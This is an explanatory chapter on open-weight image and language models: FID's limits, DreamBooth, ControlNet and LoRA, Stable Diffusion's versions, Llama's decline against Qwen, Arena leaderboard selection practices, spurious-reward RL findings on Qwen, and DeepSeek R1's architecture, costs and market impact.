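FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt. Google also scored random real photographs from COCO's training set that were unrelated to the captions. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* reports that these photographs got an FID of 2.47, far better than any of the models.

FID also combines realism and variety in one number, so a better score doesn't show which of them improved. For example, DALL-E 2 had a better FID than OpenAI's earlier model GLIDE, which scored 12.24, but people found its pictures about as realistic as GLIDE's and more varied. *CADMA* (2026) makes the same criticism of FID while still calling it the dominant benchmark for image generation.

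The guidance scale creates another problem. Developers obtained the scores in the table with scales of only 1.2 to 1.5, which keep pictures varied, but Rombach and colleagues used a scale of 10 for the sample pictures in their paper. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) tested how this choice affects FID by running three models at three guidance scales each and having people rank the nine resulting pictures for each of 100 COCO captions. The correlation between people's preferences and those implied by FID was −0.90, so the settings that scored best on FID were almost exactly those that people liked least. This is probably because strong guidance makes pictures more vivid, which people like, but less like ordinary photographs. With only three models, the result is better evidence about guidance than about differences between models.

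Otani, Togashi and colleagues provide better evidence on those differences in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). They generated pictures for 1,000 COCO captions with four models, and three people rated each picture from 1 to 5. Stable Diffusion 1.4 got the highest rating for realism, 3.09, while CogView2 got 2.19. But CogView2 had the best FID score, 29.57 against Stable Diffusion's 32.19, because FID did not detect the odd textures in its pictures. These FID scores come from a different set-up, so they can't be compared with those in the table.

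COCO is also a poor guide to what users want. Its captions describe ordinary scenes, while many people use image models to draw things that can't be photographed.

### DreamBooth and ControlNet

Open weights let people change the model itself, which they couldn't do through a website that only returned pictures. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed how to use three to five photographs to teach a model what a particular object, pet or person looks like. For someone's dog, the method labels every photograph "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning of its own. After fine-tuning, the prompt "a [V] dog in the snow" produces that dog in a new scene.

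Such training can make a model lose its ability to generate pictures of other dogs. To prevent this, the original model first generates about 1,000 pictures of "a dog", and the training program mixes them with the photographs. With Stable Diffusion, the whole process took about five minutes on one data-centre processor, which anyone could rent.

Google's DreamBooth method reproduced subjects slightly more accurately with Imagen than with Stable Diffusion. On a similarity scale where different real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774, Imagen scored 0.696 and Stable Diffusion scored 0.668. But people outside Google could use DreamBooth only with a model whose weights they had, so Google's research made Stable Diffusion more useful to the public than Imagen.

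*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which lets a user control the layout of a picture with a sketch, a depth map or the pose of a stick figure. An architect could draw the outlines of a room and have the model fill in the furniture and lighting.

ControlNet leaves the original network unchanged and trains a copy of the part that reads the image. *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023) explains that the layers connecting the copy to the original start with their parameters at zero. The copy therefore has no effect at first, and training gradually increases its influence without damaging what the original can do. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked even with fewer than 50,000 training pictures.

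### How LoRA makes retraining cheap

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters and produces a new file as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed it at Microsoft for language models (*LoRA*, 2021), and users later applied it to Stable Diffusion.

A neural network stores most of its parameters, or weights, in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. LoRA keeps each original matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a correction, which it builds by multiplying two thin matrices:

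$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small. Here is a correction with a rank of 1 for a 3 by 3 matrix:

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1 \\ 6 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Six numbers determine all nine entries. But every row is a multiple of the same row, so LoRA can't make every possible change.

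The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A 768 by 768 matrix, a size found in Stable Diffusion's first text encoder, has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 4, $B$ has 768 × 4 = 3,072 weights and $A$ has 4 × 768 = 3,072, so LoRA trains 6,144 weights, about 1 percent of the total.

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Their product is zero, so the model initially behaves as before. Training then adjusts only $A$ and $B$, which takes less memory because the computer doesn't have to track changes to the other weights. Afterwards, a user can add $BA$ to the original matrix, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original, and can subtract it later to remove the adaptation.

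LoRA relies on the idea that adapting a model to a new task requires only a simple change to its weights. Experiments by Hu and colleagues support this for language models. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, averaged 87.2 on eight GLUE tasks when LoRA trained 0.3 million parameters, and 86.4 when ordinary fine-tuning changed all 125 million. For GPT-3, LoRA reduced the size of each adaptation from 350 GB to 35 MB.

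LoRA files are small, so they are easy to share. A Stable Diffusion user can download one LoRA for a watercolour style and another for a cartoon character, and use both with the same copy of the model. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing supply of ready-made LoRAs on Hugging Face and Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Podell and colleagues report that by mid-2023 people had also built on Stable Diffusion to edit photographs, generate music and use brain scans to reconstruct what a person had seen.

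### Why many users rejected version 2.0

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, but many users stayed with version 1.5. The company had filtered sexual images out of the training data more strictly and replaced OpenAI's text encoder, CLIP, with an open alternative called OpenCLIP. Users complained that artists' names no longer produced the expected styles, and that the model had become worse at depicting celebrities and nudity.

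The new encoder also represented each token of a prompt with 1,024 numbers, while the old one used 768, so a LoRA trained on the layers that process the prompt in version 1.5 has matrices of the wrong size for version 2.0. Each add-on made for version 1.5 therefore gave its users another reason not to switch.

The new version gave users little in return. Its decoder rebuilt compressed pictures more accurately, but people didn't prefer the results. Podell and colleagues asked people to pick their favourite from pictures by four models. Version 1.5 won 7.9 percent of the time and version 2.1, which had a looser filter than 2.0, won 6.7 percent. The two versions of SDXL, the company's newer model, won the other 85 percent. SDXL used OpenAI's encoder again, alongside a larger OpenCLIP one. It nevertheless had a worse FID than both older models.

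Versions 1.5 and 2.0 were both free to download and almost the same size, so neither price nor hardware can explain why users preferred the older one. They probably preferred it for the subjects and styles it could produce and the add-ons that worked with it. SDXL made clearly better pictures, but its main network had three times as many parameters, which made it harder to run and retrain at home.

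### Influence without profit

Open weights helped Stable Diffusion spread but made it hard for Stability AI to earn money from the model. People could run it for free, and the licence let other companies build it into paid services.

Midjourney, a rival that kept its model closed, charged users a subscription. Quality doesn't seem to explain the difference in business. In 54.9 percent of 17,153 comparisons that Stability AI ran in 2023, people judged that SDXL followed the prompt better than Midjourney 5.1. Stability AI had an interest in the result and didn't ask which picture was more beautiful, but the test suggests that the two models were at least close at following prompts.

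Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024, and new investors funded the company that June. Stability AI changed its licence for later models to require larger companies to pay, but it could not apply the new terms to copies of Stable Diffusion that people already had.

### Abuse and the case for openness

Easy retraining also helps people who want to do harm. DreamBooth needs only a few photographs of a person, and people have used adapted versions of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children and of real people who did not consent. Rombach and colleagues had warned in 2021 that cheaper image generation would make manipulated pictures easier to produce, and that such pictures disproportionately harm women.

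Google gave similar reasons for keeping Imagen private. Saharia and colleagues cited harassment, misinformation and social bias, and were also concerned about the training data. Part of it came from LAION-400M, a collection of pictures and captions from the web in which an audit had found pornography and racist slurs. Rombach and colleagues had published a text-to-image model trained on the same collection.

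Podell and colleagues at Stability AI defend openness by arguing that secrecy makes a model's results harder to reproduce and its biases harder to assess. For example, Google reported that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes, but nobody outside the company could measure how strongly. This is a good argument for giving researchers access, but a developer could do that without letting everyone download the weights.

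A company that runs a closed model can block harmful prompts and ban users who keep trying. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a filter for sexual images, but anyone running the model on their own computer could turn it off. Version 2.0 was trained on more strictly filtered data, but people could still abuse the copies of version 1.5 they had already downloaded.

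## Llama and Qwen: which open models others build on

In February 2023, six months after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, Meta released Llama, a capable language model that developers could retrain in the same way. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. The largest scored 63.4 percent on MMLU, 6.6 points behind GPT-3.5, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 a few weeks later. But Llama's users had its parameters, which OpenAI did not release for either of its models. Meta meant to share them only with approved researchers, for non-commercial work, but someone posted them publicly within about a week.

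Llama became a common starting point for people adapting a language model, then lost that position to Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million downloads and Llama had 476.0 million, according to Lambert and Brand.

### A chatbot for $600

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest Llama model to follow instructions for less than $600. They started from 175 human-written examples and had OpenAI's paid model davinci-003 produce 52,000 more, which cost less than $500. OpenAI, by contrast, had people write and rank thousands of answers for InstructGPT. Fine-tuning Llama on the Stanford examples took three hours on eight data-centre processors and cost less than $100.

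The team called the result Alpaca. In the team's own blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and davinci-003 won 89. Alpaca was probably not as good as this suggests, because the comparison was small and a model can copy another's tone more easily than its knowledge. But the project showed that a university group could turn Llama into a usable chatbot in an afternoon.

### Choosing a base model

Developers choosing a base model to adapt often care more about its size than its benchmark rank, because they can only retrain a model that fits in their computers' memory. Ordinary fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for the direction in which to change it, and 12 for a more precise copy and some running averages. That comes to 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,120 GB for one with 70 billion. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original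 parameters unchanged, needs little more memory than the model itself, which is about 14 GB for the smaller model and 140 GB for the larger one. The smaller model fits on a good gaming card.

A family with many sizes therefore suits more people. It also lets a team try an idea on a small model and repeat it on a larger one with the same software. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and added smaller versions in September. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 that same month in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. But the smallest Llama 4 model, released in April 2025, had 109 billion parameters, far too many for a gaming graphics card.

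The licences also differ. Meta has allowed commercial use since Llama 2 in July 2023, but under its own terms. For example, companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission, and since Llama 3, anyone who publishes a derivative model has had to begin the model's name with "Llama". To download a Llama model from Meta's pages on Hugging Face, people must also share their contact details and wait for approval. Alibaba publishes most open Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions, and anyone can download them immediately.

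In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 662 discussions about 38 models on Hugging Face. Of the 399 topics they recorded in discussions of text models, 113 concerned access and licensing, more than any other subject, and eight concerned benchmarks. Llama users had the most trouble with access. The sample exaggerates the problem, since seven of the 21 text models were Meta's and only one was Alibaba's, and people who can download a model freely have no reason to post about access. The study also can't show how many people gave up and chose another model.

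Lambert and Brand, by contrast, credit Llama 3's success in 2024 partly to its "permissive license". This is compatible with the complaints, because Meta's terms were more permissive than a closed model's but stricter than Apache 2.0.

Llama's early start gave it an advantage in software. For example, a programmer wrote llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Llama on a laptop. But llama.cpp and similar programs soon supported other models, including Qwen, so Llama's advantage didn't last. A developer who changes base models has to fine-tune and test again, but can reuse the training data and most of the software. Switching base models is easier than replacing MiniLM in a search engine.

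### How Qwen overtook Llama

Lambert and Brand's *ATOM Report* tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It leaves out image models and embedding models such as MiniLM, which would otherwise dominate the totals. For the period up to July 2025, it uses monthly records from Hugging Face and removes days on which a model's downloads were far outside its normal range. For later months, it uses Lambert and Brand's own daily counts, unfiltered. Most of Qwen's growth came after this change, so some of it may come from spikes that the earlier method would have removed.

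Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million. Over the next six months, Qwen gained about 617 million downloads and Llama about 152 million.

The change in derivative models began earlier. The French company Mistral briefly led, with 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023. Llama's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and fell to 11 percent by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's lead to June 2024, but that was the month of the spam uploads, so the release of Qwen 2.5 that September is a safer date for the start of its rise.

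Qwen leads because it has many popular models, especially small ones. The table shows the most downloaded model in each size class on 23 May 2026 and how many of that class's top ten came from each family.

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Downloads | Qwen in top ten | Llama in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | 4 | 0 |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8 million | 7 | 3 |
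| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4 million | 4 | 4 |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 68.3 million | 4 | 2 |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 21.6 million | 3 | 5 |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 37.8 million | 4 | 0 |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million | 1 | 2 |

Qwen had the most downloaded model in only the two smallest of the seven size classes, but small models receive most of the downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three Chinese developers combined.

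To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its class at the same age:

$$\text{relative adoption} = \frac{\text{model's downloads after } t \text{ days}}{\text{tenth-placed model's downloads after } t \text{ days}}$$

Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, compared with 500,000 for the tenth-placed model in its class. Its score is the ratio of the two, 4.8. Among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 10.96 after 60 days and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored 6.71. By this measure, Qwen was also popular among large models but didn't dominate them.

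### Newer figures and other ways of counting

Hugging Face's summer 2026 report shows a much wider gap. Qwen models had about 2.045 billion downloads in the first seven months of the year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's (王, 2026, *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell*). Alibaba's own figure is more than 3 billion. Rai (2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*) says this covers six months, while 王 describes it as a cumulative total. Hugging Face's number is therefore safer to use.

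According to Constellation Research, the report also counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times as many as Llama had, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the period, so the growth didn't depend on a few big launches. Many of these uploads may involve no retraining. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) mentions 28,531 Qwen models that people had converted to a format for home computers, nearly a fifth of the total if it includes them. Lambert and Brand exclude such copies.

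Download totals depend heavily on the counting method. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, counted more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone. That is more than Lambert and Brand's total for every Llama model from November 2023 to March 2026. Praas and colleagues used public data that includes repeat downloads, and they note that some people may download a model many times to raise its count.

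*Economies of Open Intelligence* removed repeat downloads and found DeepSeek ahead of Qwen. Among models less than a year old, DeepSeek's had 9.6 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025 and Qwen's had 4.6 percent. This suggests that repeat downloads account for much of Qwen's lead over DeepSeek in the raw figures. It doesn't show that DeepSeek was the more popular base model, because the paper counts downloads of copies and adaptations under whoever uploaded them.

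Scientific papers provide a check that doesn't rely on downloads. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) used software to search 21 million articles and found 157,446 whose authors had used language models in their research since 2023. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used only one family of models, 44.2 percent used OpenAI's GPT, 22.0 percent used Qwen and 8.6 percent used Llama. Qwen also led Llama here, but by a factor of 2.6 instead of nine.

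Model choice also varied with location. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimated that 37.1 percent of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 percent of papers with no apparent link to China. A model's test scores are the same everywhere, so they can't explain this difference. Dunivin suggests that language coverage, cost and access to different platforms all affect the choice.

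### Llama 4 and the Arena ranking

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating that put one of the models, Maverick, in second place. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Arena later added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. Arena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

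Meta had also tested many other versions on Arena before the release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about 2 million Arena votes on 243 models. It found 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and 16 more on the image-understanding leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and university laboratories had none. Developers could test several versions, publish only the best one and withdraw the others.

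This raises a rating even if all the versions are equally good, because each one's rating depends partly on luck. If the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best of $N$ identical models will on average score too high by:

$$\text{gain} = c_N \sigma$$

The value of $c_N$ is about 0.56 for two models, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. In a test of this effect, Aya Vision 8B was submitted twice under different names and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 21 points, which implies a $\sigma$ of roughly 11. Luck alone would then raise the top rating among 27 identical models by about 22 points.

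Real differences between versions add to this gain. Two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, though the researchers considered them similarly good. The paper also simulated the effect of private testing, but reports it inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

Developers also received users' prompts through Arena and could train on them. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. When they fine-tuned a model, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that uses Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 percent without Arena data to 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of the training mixture. Its results on other tasks improved little.

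Arena disputed the findings, replying that any developer could test models privately and that such tests helped developers find the version people liked best. It also objected that ArenaHard uses a language model, rather than people, as the judge. That objection is fair for the training experiment, but it doesn't apply to the Aya tests, which used real votes. Any boost to a score from choosing a lucky version shrinks as the published model collects new votes. More than half of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclosed this.

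Private testing alone doesn't explain Maverick's fall from second to 32nd, since Meta had tuned the two versions differently. The episode probably damaged trust in Llama, but it came too late to be the main reason for Llama's decline, because Llama's share of new derivatives had peaked eight months earlier. Its share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 37.4 percent in January 2025, as DeepSeek's models were taking off. Lambert and Brand's figures cover only each month's top ten open models, and by August no Llama model was among them.

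Meta then began keeping some of its main models closed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Spark models, a series that began in April 2026, as closed, and Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released in August, as open. Alibaba also keeps some models closed, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.6-Plus, so the Qwen models that people build on are only part of what it offers.

### Did use follow test scores?

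The order of events suggests that scores did attract users. In Lambert and Brand's tracking of Arena scores, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Chinese models did not take the lead in total downloads until late July 2025. Lambert and Brand argue that "a small lead in model performance can create a large lead in adoption", because people choose the best open model by default.

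Users probably responded faster than the seven-month gap implies. Total downloads include old ones, so the lead in total downloads changes later than the lead in monthly downloads. In March 2025, Chinese models had 97 million total downloads and American models had 177 million. Five months later, the Chinese models were 23 million ahead, so they must have gained an average of about 20 million more downloads a month than the American models.

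But DeepSeek V3, the Chinese model that took the lead on Arena, was not among the most downloaded. It has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a gaming card, so someone who picked a small Qwen to run on one was choosing among small models rather than all open models. Qwen's small models may have had the best scores for their size, which would support Lambert and Brand's argument, but the charts they use show only the top model from each region. A proper test would compare scores and downloads within each size class.

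### When random rewards improved Qwen

A popular base model also affects what researchers believe about AI, because many of them run their experiments on it. In 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a standard choice for studying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model tries a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each reward $r$ with the average for the group:

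$$A = \frac{r - \text{average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If two of four attempts are right, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The right attempts get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones and measured the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

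| What earned a reward | Gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Training a Qwen model with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. But Llama and Ai2's OLMo models improved little or got worse when they were rewarded at random or for wrong answers.

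Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as it reasons, although it can't run the code. Before training, about 65 percent of its answers included code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. After training on useless rewards, more than 90 percent of its answers included code. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score from about 49 to 58 percent. That is less than half of the gain from random rewards, so something else must have improved too.

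In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could encourage a habit such as writing code. The training method limits how far each update can move a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Once the probability passes a limit, the method ignores rewards that would push it further away but still applies those that would push it back. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1, but it can fall below its lower limit, where only increases are applied. A token with a probability of 0.01 easily passes its upper limit of 0.012, where only decreases are applied. Over many updates, common habits become more common, even if the rewards are random.

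Leaked test questions are another possible cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8 percent. This strongly suggests that Qwen's training data contained many of the problems. In the study that discovered this, only correct rewards produced steady gains on a new set of problems. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, fit this explanation. Rewards other than the correct answer changed Qwen's score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

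*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the official prompt format lowers the untrained Qwen model's scores, so some of the gain may come from the model getting used to the format rather than getting better at mathematics.

*Checking the Checkers* also describes a study that found random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family and judged the effect of the probability limits too small to explain the gains. That study attributes the gains to how strong the model already is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) questions whether the model's strength is enough to explain them. It reports training two versions of OLMo-2, taken from slightly different stages of training, on exactly the same answers and random rewards. The outcomes differed, so what a model has already learned must matter as well as which answers happen to earn rewards.

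Shao and colleagues took two published training methods that other researchers had tested mainly on Qwen and tried them on other model families. One method uses a model's most common answer as the reward, and the other trains on a single problem. Both worked consistently on Qwen but, with few exceptions, failed to improve Llama and OLMo, so Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on several families. Dunivin found 18,011 papers from the first half of 2026 that used Qwen alongside at least one other family, and 3,544 that used only Qwen. A quirk of Qwen would be much harder to notice in the Qwen-only papers.

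## DeepSeek: low prices and open weights

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released the language model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of the time, at about a twenty-seventh of the price, and anyone could download it. By late November 2026, the company's V4.1 Flash 1017 was handling 40 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter. It was also cheap and open but, unlike R1, did not score near the top on benchmarks.

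### R1 and o1 in January 2025

R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, compared them on ten tests for which OpenAI had published o1's scores. Each model led on five. These are seven of the ten:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
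| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek's announcement (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", which was fair for mathematics but overstated its factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two companies may have run the tests differently. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in Arena's style-corrected ranking.

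The prices were much further apart. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, according to VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. A question with 1,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output would have cost 31.5 cents with o1 and 1.2 cents with R1.

DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which let other companies sell access to it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) points out that the cost of renting processors therefore limited what anyone could charge. DeepSeek also allowed people to train other models on R1's answers.

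R1 showed users its reasoning, while OpenAI hid o1's. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes R1 as the first reasoning model to disclose its steps in full. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, however, DeepSeek had already displayed them in a free preview. Visible steps let users find where a calculation went wrong, and other developers could use them to train their own models.

### How a mixture of experts saves computing

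DeepSeek made R1 by retraining the base version of V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. A conventional model of the same size would need about 18 times as much calculation per token. V3 needs less because it is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a component called the router picks eight of them for each token.

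The router gives every expert a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for how well it suits the token. It keeps the experts with the highest scores and weights their outputs by:

$$g_i = \frac{s_i}{\text{sum of the chosen experts' scores}}$$

Suppose there are four experts with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the router picks the top two. The first gets a weight of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and the second gets 0.4. The model doesn't run the other two for this token.

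If the router kept choosing the same experts, the processors that held them would be overloaded while others sat idle. During training, DeepSeek adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's score, and reduces the bonus for busy experts and increases it for underused ones. In the example, a bonus of 0.2 would lift the third expert to 0.7, ahead of the second. The bonus affects only which experts the router picks, and the weights still come from the original scores. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) presents this as an improvement on earlier methods, which balanced the work by adding a penalty that could make the model worse.

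The whole model must still be in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, that takes 671 GB. The design saves money for a company that serves many customers at once, but it doesn't help someone with a gaming graphics card. Most people could benefit from R1's open weights only through a company that hosted the model.

V3 also uses less memory for attention, the part of the calculation in which each token uses information from earlier ones. A language model normally stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token in each layer, one for calculating how relevant the token is and one for the information it contributes. In a long conversation, these numbers can fill much of a processor's memory. V3 compresses both sets into one short list and reconstructs what it needs from the list. If compression reduced 10,000 numbers per token to 500, for example,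 the same memory could hold 20 times as much text, and one processor could serve more customers.

### What the training cost of V3 includes

DeepSeek's widely quoted figure for training V3 is $5.576 million, which it calculated from the time its Nvidia H800 processors ran:

$$2.788 \text{ million processor hours} \times \$2 = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

The total includes $5.328 million for the main training on 14.8 trillion tokens, $238,000 for extending the length of text V3 could handle, and $10,000 for the final training. It leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek acknowledges in its report, and it also leaves out salaries. The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total doesn't show what DeepSeek spent buying processors.

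Guo and colleagues calculated, by the same method, that turning V3's base model into R1 cost another $294,000. More than two thirds of that was spent on an experimental version called R1-Zero.

For comparison, Taboga cites Stanford University's estimates of computing costs: $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama model uses all its parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses, which explains part of the difference. DeepSeek probably trained V3 more cheaply, but the figure for V3 comes from the company, and Taboga notes that later analyses questioned the company's claims.

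### R1's training method and its spread

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method its researchers had introduced in 2024. GRPO compares each attempt at a question with the average for a group of attempts, as did the training in the Qwen experiments with random rewards.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict how much reward an attempt will receive. That network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computing that the second network would need.

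DeepSeek generated 16 attempts per question. Suppose four are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt is scored (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common failure. If all 16 attempts are right, they all earn the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

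R1-Zero learned to reason by this method alone, without human-written examples. A program checked its mathematical answers and ran its code, and also rewarded it for putting its reasoning in the required place. Over about 5.3 million attempts, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning became much longer, and it rechecked earlier steps more often.

But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with several thousand readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered the programming score. Guo and colleagues used it anyway because people preferred the more readable answers.

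DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them on subjects such as writing and translation, and finished with more reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include R1, explains that DeepSeek at first used only fixed rules to reward reasoning because a model can learn to exploit the flaws in rewards based on preferences. DeepSeek added preference-based rewards once the model could already reason well.

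Other developers could adopt the method because DeepSeek published it in detail. The company also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples and released them, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers soon developed variants of GRPO, and *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) cites two of them. Guo and colleagues had acknowledged that R1 sometimes reasoned too long about simple questions, and the 2025 paper also cites several methods for shortening a model's reasoning. Counts of R1's tokens or downloads don't include this influence on other models.

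### How investors and rivals reacted

Share prices fell sharply a few days after R1's release, once outside analyses and usage data had circulated. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares this with the reaction to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

| | After R1 (24–27 January 2025) | After Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
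| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

Taboga argues that R1's low costs made investors question how many chips AI would need, so they sold Nvidia shares. Kimi K3 also scored near the top of the tests, but it cost only 29 percent less to run on the Intelligence Index than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's best models. Investors therefore had reason to see it as another competitor at existing prices, which was a greater threat to other Chinese AI companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax.

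This explanation fits the pattern, but other news also affected prices. Companies reported earnings in both periods, and the war between the US and Iran escalated again during the second. Taboga does not try to separate these effects.

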